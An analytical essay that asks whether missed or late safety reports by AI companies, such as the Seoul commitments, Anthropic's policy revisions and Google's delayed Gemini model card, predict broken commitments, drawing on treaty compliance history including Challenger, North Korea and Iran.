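# Do missed reports and late paperwork predict the failure of AI safety commitments?

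## What are low-stakes reporting duties, and what might they warn of?

A reporting duty is an obligation to tell others something by a set time or in a set form. Examples include notifying a regulator of an accident, submitting data on a weapons stockpile, and publishing a safety document with a new product. Treaties, statutes and company pledges attach these duties to a larger promise, the main commitment, so that outsiders can see whether it is being kept.

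At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed voluntary safety commitments that combined a low-stakes reporting duty with a high-stakes promise. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the text. The reporting duty was to publish one document, a policy on severe risks, within nine months, before the next summit in France in February 2025. The companies also promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. A company that kept this promise could lose its place in the market.

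A lapse in a low-stakes reporting duty is a report that is missing, late, incomplete or false. It is useful as a warning only if the main commitment is more likely to fail after a lapse than such commitments usually are. The lapse must also come early enough for a government, a customer or another signatory to act, so one that appears in the same week as the failure is too late.

### Safety frameworks and model cards

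Two kinds of document recur in the AI cases. The first is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Companies also call it a "preparedness framework" or "responsible scaling policy", among other names. Its central rule is that if tests show a model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before it goes further. The main commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

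Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best policy scored 34% and the median was 18%. Wording was part of the problem. Most companies say that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its word. Researchers cannot test whether an early warning sign predicts failure if they cannot recognise the failure.

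A model card is a report on a single model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed it as a standard format, so that users could compare models on ethics and fairness as well as the usual performance measures. For the most capable models, the card, also called a system card, has since become the main public record of capabilities, safety tests and remaining risks.

### Three senses of "low-stakes"

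A duty can be low-stakes because it takes little effort, because missing it brings little punishment, or because missing it does little direct harm. Often all three are true of the same duty, but not always.

An incident report may take an afternoon to write and still lose the company customers once it becomes public. Withholding it saves almost no work but may protect the company's reputation. A duty can also take a lot of work and have little consequence if missed. For example, Anthropic's first policy required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months, though this was a testing deadline rather than a reporting duty. The tests took a great deal of staff effort. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished the latest round three days late and judged the risk minimal. The policy was voluntary, so no regulator could fine the company for the delay.

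Harm can also be high where effort and punishment are low. If a company discovered that a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, had been stolen, warning other developers would take minutes. Under a voluntary scheme, nobody would be fined for sending the warning two weeks late, but the other developers would remain open to the same attack in the meantime. A company can also be punished for missing paperwork that takes little effort, even when the lapse does no immediate damage. In California, as Stelling and colleagues note, a large developer faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what would count as a violation remains unclear.

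A company that misses a deadline for a task that takes a lot of work may simply be short of staff. That excuse is less convincing when the task takes little work, so missing it might reveal more about the company.

### Four kinds of lapse

A single safety report can be missing, then late, then incomplete. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one. According to *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, a "minimal" model card followed a month later and lacked substantive detail about outside testing. A longer report appeared in late June.

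A report can be called missing only once someone has established that the company owed it. Google disputed that it had broken any promise. Its head of product for Gemini said in April that the company regarded the model as an "experimental" release, and in August a spokesperson told Fortune that Google was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul (*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). The lawmakers behind the letter asked the company to define deployment clearly. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had similarly published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

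*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, with no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. A developer that doesn't report an incident there breaches no local reporting duty, so its silence is little evidence of whether it will keep its other promises. Where the survey did find reporting duties, each required a single actor to report on what it controls itself, so the party under scrutiny also writes the report.

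Incomplete reports pose a different problem because they are so common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that documentation tends to cover training data and intended use but neglect limitations and evaluation. If most developers leave such gaps, a gap does little to show which of them will break their commitments.

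False reports are the hardest for outsiders to identify. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post on the 2024 revision, accused the company of misstating one of its thresholds in a test report and came close to calling it a lie. The writer later withdrew the criticism as wrong.

### Four forms of erosion

A regime is a set of rules, the parties bound by them, and the bodies that oversee them. It erodes when it loses influence over behaviour. Erosion takes four forms: breach, formal withdrawal, rewriting the rules, and neglect.

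The legal form of the promise largely determines which of these is easiest. A state can usually withdraw from a treaty after giving notice, but it cannot change the text without the other parties. A company cannot withdraw from a statute or change it. It can change its own voluntary pledge alone, so it seldom needs to breach one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that leading AI developers revise their pledges unilaterally and report on themselves without outside verification, while rivals can undercut any company that spends heavily on safety.

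Legal rules now make some of the small duties in these pledges binding. California requires large developers to publish a framework, to justify material changes to it within thirty days and to report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a changelog with each update. In California, at least, the company still decides whether to deploy.

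Neglect, where a promise stands but nobody acts on it, is the least visible form of failure. An undated version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of company policies kept by the research organisation METR, names six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not yet published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. A missing framework is a reporting lapse, but it also leaves the main commitment without effect, because a company that never sets a threshold can never cross one. Counting it as both the lapse and the failure would make the prediction true by definition, so a fair test needs a separate, later event to predict.

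### Why rewriting is hard to score

After its three-day overrun, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. The forum critic called the new rule weaker but thought six months was "fine for now". A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* blamed the drafting of the old rule, which set a completion date for tests whose length nobody knew in advance. A missed deadline followed by a looser one could mean that a company is learning from experience or that it is lowering its standards.

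The stakes were higher in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) argued that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were negative at first but ended with a more favourable view. They feared that the company had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that competitors would use the change as an excuse. But they observed that existing safeguards stayed in place, and argued that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also pointed out that the old policy already had an escape clause, which allowed weaker safeguards if competitors did not match the required ones.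 How firm the original commitment had been is therefore open to dispute.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed each change. The accounts failed to identify 64% of material changes, including additions, on a strict reading, and 30% on a lenient reading that accepted a mention of the general class of commitment. The exact percentages deserve some caution because language models did much of the coding and no second human coded independently. Zhu also stresses that the percentages don't show why the companies made the changes.

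A workable test is to compare the old and new texts, ignoring motive, and count a rule as weakened if the new version permits something the old one forbade. Both of Anthropic's changes count as weakening on this test, whatever their merits. The test will also count some sensible corrections as weakening, which inflates the number of failures that lapses appear to predict. A test based on reasons would be fairer but harder to apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, commits the company to try not to make its safety goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them, but an outsider has little means of checking why a goal changed.

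### Prediction, cause and prevention

Discussions of late paperwork often run three claims together: that lapses predict erosion, that lapses cause erosion, and that punishing lapses prevents erosion.

Suppose a company halves its safety staff. Its model cards begin to arrive late, and a year later it loosens its thresholds because too few people remain to run the tests. The late cards predicted the change without causing it. If lateness had carried a fine, the company might have published its cards on time and still loosened its thresholds. At a different company, missing cards might themselves do damage, because outsiders who could have objected in time never learned what the tests found.

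Each claim needs its own evidence. Testing prediction only requires following many commitments and checking whether those with lapses fail more often. Causation is harder to show, because whatever disrupted the reporting may also have undermined the commitment. Testing whether punishment works requires cases in which enforcement of the reporting duty changed, to see whether the main commitment then fared better or worse. Punishment may also make lapses less useful for prediction, since a company punished for every late card has reason to file on time whether or not it intends to keep the main commitment.

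### The four possible outcomes

For prediction, every case falls into one of four groups.

| | Main commitment failed | Main commitment held |
|---|---|---|
| **A lapse came first** | Warned failure | False alarm |
| **Reports were in order** | Unwarned failure | Quiet success |

The order of events determines each case's group, which can make the theory look better supported than it is. Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024 and dropped its pause commitment sixteen months after disclosing the delay. If a testing deadline counted as a reporting duty, this would be a warned failure, although few observers could have predicted the dropped commitment from the late tests.

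Cases where reports arrive on time and the commitment holds are the hardest to find, because nobody has a reason to write about them. A collection of well-known cases will therefore include too few. Without them, it is impossible to judge how much more common late or missed reports are among commitments that fail than among those that hold, and that difference determines how useful they are as a warning sign.

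Whether a late report counts as a false alarm also depends on how long one waits for a failure. Suppose Google's deployment promise held for a year after its late model card in 2025 but failed in the third year. The late card would count as a false alarm over one year and a correct warning over three. The period has to be fixed before the counting starts.

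## Why might a missed report foretell a broken commitment?

Even if commitments failed more often after missed reports, a regulator or treaty partner would still need to know why, because the right response to a lapse depends on the reason. A company that files late because it has too few staff may need more time or help, while one that is testing whether anybody notices needs a prompt objection.

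The five main explanations are a common cause, revealed priority, habituation, probing and concealment. They differ on who will miss reports, whether the lapse comes before or after the breach, and what will stop it.

### Common cause

When an organisation's staff, money or management attention runs short, managers protect the tasks whose neglect would show immediately. Reports are easy to postpone because nothing visible happens when they are late. If the shortage continues, it also affects the testing and maintenance that the main commitment depends on, so the late report and the later failure have the same cause.

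The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the loss of the shuttle in January 1986, described a shortage of this kind. The number of safety staff at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the booster rockets, fell as flights became more frequent. At headquarters, the chief engineer oversaw safety for the whole agency with a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Nobody analysed the trend in damage to the O-rings, the seals in the booster joints. Engineers had found damage in the main joints after one of the first nine flights and after more than half of the next sixteen.

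NASA deliberately reduced reporting in the same period. In 1983 it stopped requiring its project offices to report flight safety problems and trends to the managers of the shuttle programme. The safety director who proposed the change later said he had wanted to streamline the system for routine operations. Failing to report a safety problem to those managers no longer broke a rule, so an observer who counted only missed reports would have overlooked the change.

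If a shortage of resources causes both missed reports and broken commitments, both should be more common after budget cuts, reorganisations and sudden growth in workload. The same organisation should also fall behind on unrelated duties, and extra staff should improve both its reporting and its conduct. But a shortage that affects only reporting wouldn't foretell a broken commitment. A company with an overstretched legal department and a well-staffed safety team may publish late and still keep its promises.

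### Revealed priority

Revealed priority concerns willingness, and a simple signalling model shows how it works. Suppose there are two types of actor. A willing actor intends to keep the main commitment and values showing others that it does. An unwilling actor does not. Either type files a report if

*v* + *s* > *c*

where *v* is the value the actor places on being open about the commitment, *s* is the penalty or embarrassment it avoids by filing, and *c* is the cost of filing. Let *v* be 5 for the willing actor and 0 for the unwilling one.

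- If filing costs 1 and nobody punishes a lapse, only the willing actor files. A missing report identifies the unwilling one.
- If filing costs 1 and a lapse brings a penalty of 2, both file, and the report shows nothing about intentions.
- If filing costs 10 and the penalty is still 2, neither files, and the missing report shows nothing either.

A missed report is therefore most revealing when reporting is easy and the penalty for missing it is small. In practice, reporting never separates willing from unwilling actors perfectly, because willing actors sometimes forget and many unwilling ones file out of routine or to keep up appearances. Still, missing an easy report is much stronger evidence of unwillingness than filing one is of willingness. Suppose that 2 in 100 willing actors miss an easy report, against 20 in 100 unwilling ones. A missed report is then ten times as common among the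 unwilling, while a filed report is only slightly more common among the willing, at 98 in 100 against 80.

The two types have counterparts in arms control. Roberts (2001) observed in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that some states had joined agreements intending to cheat, and that securing compliance from unwilling states is a fundamentally different problem from securing it from willing ones. If revealed priority explains a lapse, the actor should have ample means to file, and offers of help should make little difference. A fine should produce the report without making the actor any more willing to keep the main commitment.

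The model's weak point is its assumption that each actor is a single decision-maker. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, a study of why states keep or break treaties, noted that a government usually contains both supporters and opponents of a treaty. In a company, too, the people who write the safety report may have no say in whether a product is released. A late report may therefore reflect only one office's priorities, not those of the people who will decide whether to keep the commitment.

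### Habituation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch because it looked to her like "a typical case of misconduct", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind in the archives, where she found that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and followed it consistently.

Vaughan called what had happened the normalisation of deviance, and *System Effects* sets out how it develops. Engineers find unexpected damage, analyse it, judge it tolerable and approve the next flight. The shuttle returns safely, which seems to confirm their judgement, and the decision becomes a precedent for later ones. Over time the evidence of danger becomes hard to interpret. A flight with damage is followed by one with little or none, or the damage occurs in circumstances so unusual that nobody expects them again, or it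 occurs so often that it looks normal. New staff who object learn that this is how the organisation works.

Oversight did not interrupt the process, because NASA's four-tier review before each launch relied on the project engineers' own assessments and ratified them. Vaughan called this structural secrecy, although the O-ring problem was common knowledge at the agency. She found the same pattern in the history of the foam debris that destroyed a second shuttle, Columbia, 17 years later.

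In Vaughan's account, people at NASA came to accept damaged hardware as normal while still holding the reviews the rules required. Habituation can therefore run its full course without any missed reports to warn of it. Her account supports treating late reports as a warning only if we also assume that people who get used to late reports will get used to breaking more important rules.

One detail from the Presidential Commission comes closer to that step. After a primary seal failed on a flight in 1985, the booster project manager at Marshall placed a launch constraint on the next six flights, formally declaring the problem serious enough to justify not launching. NASA's rules required Marshall to inform the programme's managers, but it did not. The project manager then regularly waived the constraint. For about six months before the accident, the programme's managers therefore lacked a notice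 that would have taken little effort to send. It is doubtful that the notice would have changed anything if, as Vaughan maintains, everyone already knew about the O-rings and believed them safe enough to fly.

If habituation is the cause, deviations will likely grow in small steps, and staff will likely discuss them openly and cite each harmless outcome as a reason for the next exception. Punishing individuals will probably achieve little. After Challenger, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions were transferred or retired early, but NASA still came to accept the foam debris.

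### Probing

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which was arguably still the edge, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union later built a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing inland. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought the American silence had contributed to the choice of site, but they call it speculation that the Soviet Union was deliberately testing the American response.

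An actor that wants more freedom but fears the consequences can start with a deviation small enough to explain away. If nobody objects, it tries a larger one; otherwise it retreats and blames a misunderstanding. A late report suits this purpose because there are many innocent excuses for it. Detection alone won't stop such an actor. As Roberts recalls, the strategist Fred Iklé argued in 1961 that a state will not be deterred if it expects to withstand the reaction.

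Probing and habituation can look alike from outside, because in both cases the deviations grow while nobody intervenes. The response to an objection should distinguish them, since an actor that is testing others should stop soon after they protest, while an organisation that has come to see its conduct as normal will probably defend it.

Probing does not always end in failure, either. The United States also probed, covering missile silos with opaque shelters during building work despite a promise not to obstruct verification. The two sides settled that issue in a later agreement. The Soviet Union eventually admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a breach and agreed to eliminate it, and the treaty stayed in force throughout the dispute.

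### Concealment

In cases of concealment, the actor first breaches the commitment or prepares to, and then withholds or falsifies the information that would expose it. A report withheld for this reason cannot predict the breach. At best, it helps outsiders discover the breach sooner, which is still useful if most of the harm is yet to come.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq submitted declarations about its nuclear programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors checked what it had declared but did not search undeclared sites. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* (Dorn and Scott, 2000) notes that Iraq was able to acquire and store some 400 tonnes of undeclared uranium. Iraq's reports left out this crucial information, and routine inspections could not reveal the omission.

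False reports can serve the same purpose. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, but the Japanese cruiser Atago and the Italian cruiser Gorizia were each 20 percent larger than announced. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, cite these ships as evidence that some treaty violations are deliberate.

An actor with something to hide has good reason to report on time, since a missing report invites questions. Concealment should therefore produce selective gaps, in which routine data arrive on time but one awkward item is absent or false, and the actor resists inspection. Help with paperwork will not fill such a gap, nor will a fine for late reports, unless the fine exceeds what the actor expects to lose by telling the truth.

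### The case that most lapses are innocent

Chayes and Chayes argue that states generally intend to keep their treaties, and that most apparent breaches come from ambiguity, incapacity or time lags rather than deliberate violation.

Ambiguity means the parties can reasonably disagree about what they owe, as Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency did over when Iran had to submit design information for new nuclear facilities. Incapacity means a state lacks the money, expertise or administration to do what it promised. Time lags arise because a treaty may require social and economic changes that take years, so a check made too early is misleading.

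Their best evidence on reporting concerns the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to cut chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after its signature, only about half of the member states had fully met their duty to report annual consumption. An expert group found that the great majority of the others were developing countries, most of which could not report without technical help. Yet members had strengthened the treaty in 1990, replacing the original target of a 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out. In this case a missing report was a sign of weak administration, and a shortage of people to collect data did not by itself make a country use more of the chemicals.

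More generally, Chayes and Chayes attribute failures to file reports to weak bureaucracies or low domestic priority, and regard such lapses as "technical" because reporting is seldom central to the bargain. Their second cause, low priority, partly supports the revealed-priority explanation, but a government that cares little about a report may still care a great deal about the treaty. It would take data to show how often governments that neglect reports also care little about the treaty, and Chayes and Chayes don't claim to have answered that question. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the general level of compliance with treaties, and they assume good faith because doing so is useful for improving compliance.

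Incapacity is a weak excuse for an AI company that can afford to train a leading model, though a small developer might honestly claim it. Ambiguity is a more plausible excuse. When Google argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release, it was disputing what its commitment required and when.

Their remedy also suggests a way to make a lapse more informative. They recommend asking for an explanation, clarifying the rule and offering help, so that innocent excuses are ruled out one at a time until only wilful violators remain. A report that is still missing after clarification and help has far fewer possible explanations than a first missed report.

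### Why a good record may mean little

Downs and colleagues accept that states comply with most treaties but dispute the conclusions drawn from this. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She finds that its orchestras make about as few mistakes in concerts as those of a rival district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her district's orchestras switched to easier music. States also choose what they sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating agreements they expect to break.

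They measure difficulty by the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain from a mutual cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies, and as the cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit. Each country can deter the other only by threatening to raise its own tariffs again for long enough to wipe out the gain from cheating. A 5 percent cut requires a threat of two periods of retaliation, and even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general result is that states unable to punish one another will sign shallow treaties and then comply with them.

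The argument applies especially to reporting, which is usually among the least demanding duties in a treaty. A high filing rate shows that the parties will do something easy, but it is poor evidence that they would scrap weapons or delay a profitable product.

It also changes what the Montreal example shows. Downs and colleagues cite economists who concluded that the protocol largely codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. If so, a country that missed its reports had little reason to break the main commitment anyway. The example shows that missed reports can be harmless when a treaty requires little, but we can't infer from it what they mean under a more demanding treaty.

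The two sides also disagree about how to improve compliance, and both cite the same success. For more than two decades, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with modest results. In 1978 they required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that authorities could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could detain a ship without the required certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because checking became easier at the same time as penalties became heavier, it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more.

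The sceptics' evidence is not decisive either. Downs and colleagues concede that some arms agreements from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions. They suspect these cuts look deeper than they were, because they are measured against the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed.

### Reporting as a substitute for restraint

Good reporting might even be a sign of trouble. An actor facing demands for a burdensome limit can offer to publish reports instead. The reports reassure critics and weaken the case for anything stricter, even though the actor hasn't changed its conduct. If this argument is right, the actors most eager to avoid restraint would file the most punctual and polished reports.

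The treaty literature offers parallels, but no direct proof. Chayes and Chayes note that some states joined human rights treaties to appease a constituency, with little intention of carrying them out. They also describe how the Reagan administration, while developing a space-based missile defence, set up a legal unit to check each test against the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. Downs and colleagues argue that Mediterranean governments reached consensus on a pollution plan by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. In each case an actor met a formal requirement while giving up little freedom. None of these cases shows that reports replaced a limit that would otherwise have existed. Studies of firms that disclose their own violations to the US Environmental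 Protection Agency can test a related question.

If substitution occurs, reporting should improve when pressure for binding limits rises, without a matching change in conduct. Missed reports would also be a weaker warning sign, because some of the commitments most likely to fail would have the best paperwork.

### What each explanation predicts

Several explanations can be true of the same actor. A company short of staff may miss a report by accident, notice that nobody objected, and comply less the next time. The predictions below are therefore tendencies. Without evidence of how the actor responded to help or to an objection, the order of events will seldom be enough to tell which explanations apply.

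| Explanation | Who lapses | Order of events | Help or penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Actors short of staff, money or attention | Usually the report first, then the main commitment | Help improves both; penalties may only move staff from one task to the other |
| Revealed priority | Actors able to file but unwilling to keep the commitment | The lapse comes first, often at an early deadline | Help does little; penalties produce reports without changing intentions |
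| Habituation | Organisations with a run of harmless exceptions | Small deviations grow slowly, sometimes with complete paperwork | Penalties on individuals do little; independent reviewers may help |
| Probing | Actors that want more freedom and fear a reaction | A small lapse, then silence from others, then a larger one | A prompt, credible objection works; help does not |
| Concealment | Actors with a breach to hide | The breach or its preparation first, then a selective gap or false report | Inspection works better than either |
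| Innocent lapse | Newcomers, poorer actors and those with unclear duties | A lapse with no later failure | Help and clearer rules work; penalties are mostly wasted |
| Substitution | Few lapses, even among actors avoiding restraint | Good reports continue while conduct stays the same or worsens | Neither works if aimed at reporting; only limits on conduct do |

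## In which treaties did reporting fail before the main obligations?

In five cases from arms control and climate policy, a government failed to report and later left the agreement or came close to leaving. The order of events differed, and North Korea comes closest to a case in which missed reporting gave warning. Iran was probably already building the plant that its missing report would have disclosed. Russia stopped sharing data on its conventional forces on the day it stopped accepting limits on them. After it refused nuclear inspections, it still seems to have stayed close to the warhead limits. The United States missed its greenhouse gas report after its president had ordered it out of the Paris Agreement.

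### North Korea: an agreement nearly five years late

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Each of these members must bring a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into force within 18 months of joining, so that others can check its compliance. The state then sends the agency an initial report on its nuclear material, which inspectors verify. North Korea joined on 12 December 1985, so its agreement was due in June 1987. The agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, "nearly five years overdue", as Fischer wrote in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997).

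The agency was partly to blame for the first missed deadline. It had sent North Korea the wrong form of agreement, according to Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), and nobody in Pyongyang, Vienna or Washington noticed until North Korea rejected the draft as an infringement of its sovereignty. By then the 18 months were over. The agency sent the correct form and allowed another 18 months, but these also passed without an agreement. The United States then prodded the agency, but it took no serious action. An observer could reasonably have blamed the lapse on a clerical error in mid-1987, but not by the end of 1988.

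North Korea next tied its signature to American conduct. The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea Nukes*, published in November 1991, reports that it demanded the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons from South Korea and legal assurances that the United States would not use such weapons against the North. This explanation can be partly tested against events. President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons in September 1991. In January 1992 the United States and South Korea cancelled that year's joint military exercise, and a senior American official met a North Korean counterpart. North Korea concluded the agreement after that meeting, according to History News Network's *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2006). Either the stated reason was sincere or North Korea had learned that an overdue document gave it leverage in negotiations.

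North Korea kept building nuclear facilities throughout this period. An American satellite had photographed the foundations of a new reactor at Yongbyon in 1980. The reactor began operating in 1986, and work on a plant able to extract plutonium from its fuel started around 1987, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Neither facility in itself broke the treaty, since members may run reactors and separate plutonium under inspection, but there were no inspections because the agreement was missing.

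American intelligence followed both North Korea's nuclear construction and its delay over safeguards. Alarm grew as construction advanced, while the delay alone had caused little. Declassified papers summarised in *North Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Wampler, 2003) show that on 28 May 1987, two weeks before the first deadline, the CIA noted that North Korea had been slow to comply but saw "no indication" of an active weapons programme. In November 1988 it mentioned both the delay and a nuclear capability of undetermined use. By March 1989 it described a rapid expansion of nuclear activities. In talking points prepared for a visit to China, the US State Department (1991) listed North Korea's refusal to accept safeguards together with the reactor and a probable plutonium plant, and estimated that the country could not build a weapon before the mid-1990s.

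Late safeguards agreements were common, which was a good reason not to read much into them. Delegates at the treaty's 1990 review conference drafted a text, reproduced in IAEA's *Fourth NPT Review Conference* (1990), expressing concern that 51 members had yet to conclude their agreements, though the conference adopted no final declaration. Most of these states had little or nothing to inspect. When the British minister William Waldegrave was asked in parliament that June which members had nuclear programmes outside the safeguards system, he named one with significant facilities, North Korea, according to Hansard (1990). Treating every overdue agreement as a warning would have flagged 51 states, and also requiring significant nuclear facilities would have left only North Korea. That narrower test would have missed Syria, which also lacked an agreement until 1992 and which the IAEA's board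 concluded in 2011 had later built a reactor in secret.

### North Korea: from a false report to withdrawal

North Korea finally submitted its initial report on 4 May 1992. Fischer notes that the agency had officially known only of a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a related test assembly. The report added a working reactor, a fuel factory, the plutonium plant and two much larger reactors under construction. North Korea also showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it in one operation in 1990.

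The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) dates the first inconsistencies in the agency's laboratory results to July 1992. The plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and neither matched the waste supposedly from the same operation. The analysis pointed to several operations, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared, but nobody knew whether the difference was grams or kilograms. The United States supplied satellite images of two undeclared structures that looked like waste stores, which North Korea had tried to hide with trees and other camouflage. Waste from these sites might have shown how much plutonium was undeclared.

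North Korea refused access, saying the sites were military. On 9 February 1993 the agency's director general formally requested a special inspection. On 12 March, just after the United States and South Korea had resumed their joint exercise, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It blamed American nuclear threats and said the agency was no longer impartial.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal with one day left. Under an October 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The agreement lasted eight years and collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 with evidence of a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea ordered the inspectors out in December, left the treaty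 in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

The lead time depends on which lapse and which failure one counts. The first missed deadline came five years and nine months before the withdrawal notice and about fifteen and a half years before the final exit. The false initial report came only ten months before the notice. The longer intervals make the missed deadline look like a better warning than it was, because much of what led to the exit in 2003, including the enrichment programme and the end of the fuel deliveries, came after the 1994 agreement. The false report has the stronger link to what followed, since the dispute over its contents led directly to the demand for access and then to the notice. But it was useful as a warning only because inspectors had samples to compare it with. A record of only whether reports had arrived would have shown an improvement in May 1992,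 when North Korea submitted the false report.

### Iran: when must a state declare a new plant?

Iran's lapse concerned the deadline for reporting new nuclear facilities. Code 3.1, part of the technical rules attached to each safeguards agreement, sets this deadline. The 1976 version normally required a state to report a facility at least 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, so a state could build a plant for years without telling anyone. In the early 1990s the agency changed the rule to require a report as soon as a state decides to build (Carnegie Endowment, 2009). Iran accepted the new version in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz.

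On 25 March 2007, a day after the UN Security Council imposed further sanctions, an Iranian government spokesman announced a partial suspension of cooperation until the Council returned the nuclear file to the agency, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*. In a letter to the agency four days later, Iran also made a legal argument. It said that the modified code had been "accepted in 2003, but not yet ratified by the parliament", as quoted by the IAEA (2007), and that Iran would revert to the 1976 rule. The next day, the agency asked Iran to reconsider. Its legal adviser later stated that neither side could suspend such provisions without the other's consent (IAEA, 2009). Iran's ratification argument is less credible because Iran did not raise it during the four years in which it accepted the rule.

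On 21 September 2009, two and a half years after the suspension, Iran told the agency that it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom. Inspectors who visited in October found that construction was well advanced. The site had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but Iran had not yet installed any.

The two available chronologies, both in IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), differ on whether the suspension came before the secret plant.

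- Iran told the agency that its atomic energy organisation had received the site in the second half of 2007 and had started building then, as a reserve in case of a military attack on Natanz. On this account the suspension came first. It also made a difference, because Iran expected the plant to operate only in 2011, and under the old rule no declaration would yet have been due.
- Commercial satellite images indicated building at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Several governments alleged that design work on the plant had also begun in 2006. If they were right, Iran had already withheld a report that it undisputedly owed, and in March 2007 it found a legal argument for a silence that had begun earlier.

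The images fit the second account better but do not prove it. Iran said that Fordow was one of several sites first prepared as emergency centres for various organisations, so the building work in 2006 may not have been for an enrichment plant. Under the agency's reading of the rules, the difference hardly mattered, because Iran should have immediately reported its decision to build the plant, even if it made that decision in late 2007.

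The suspension did not show outsiders that a secret plant existed, because Iran also withheld early design information for an ordinary power station at Darkhovin, where construction was not due to start until 2011. The agency requested that information in December 2007 and received it in the same week as the Fordow declaration. The suspension did show that Iran wanted the freedom to withhold early design information. By November 2009 Iran was the only state with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that was not applying the modified rule. As with North Korea, the lapse stood out once observers compared Iran with other states that had something to declare. The lapse was least useful to governments with good intelligence, some of which gave the agency extensive details of the secret plant's design.

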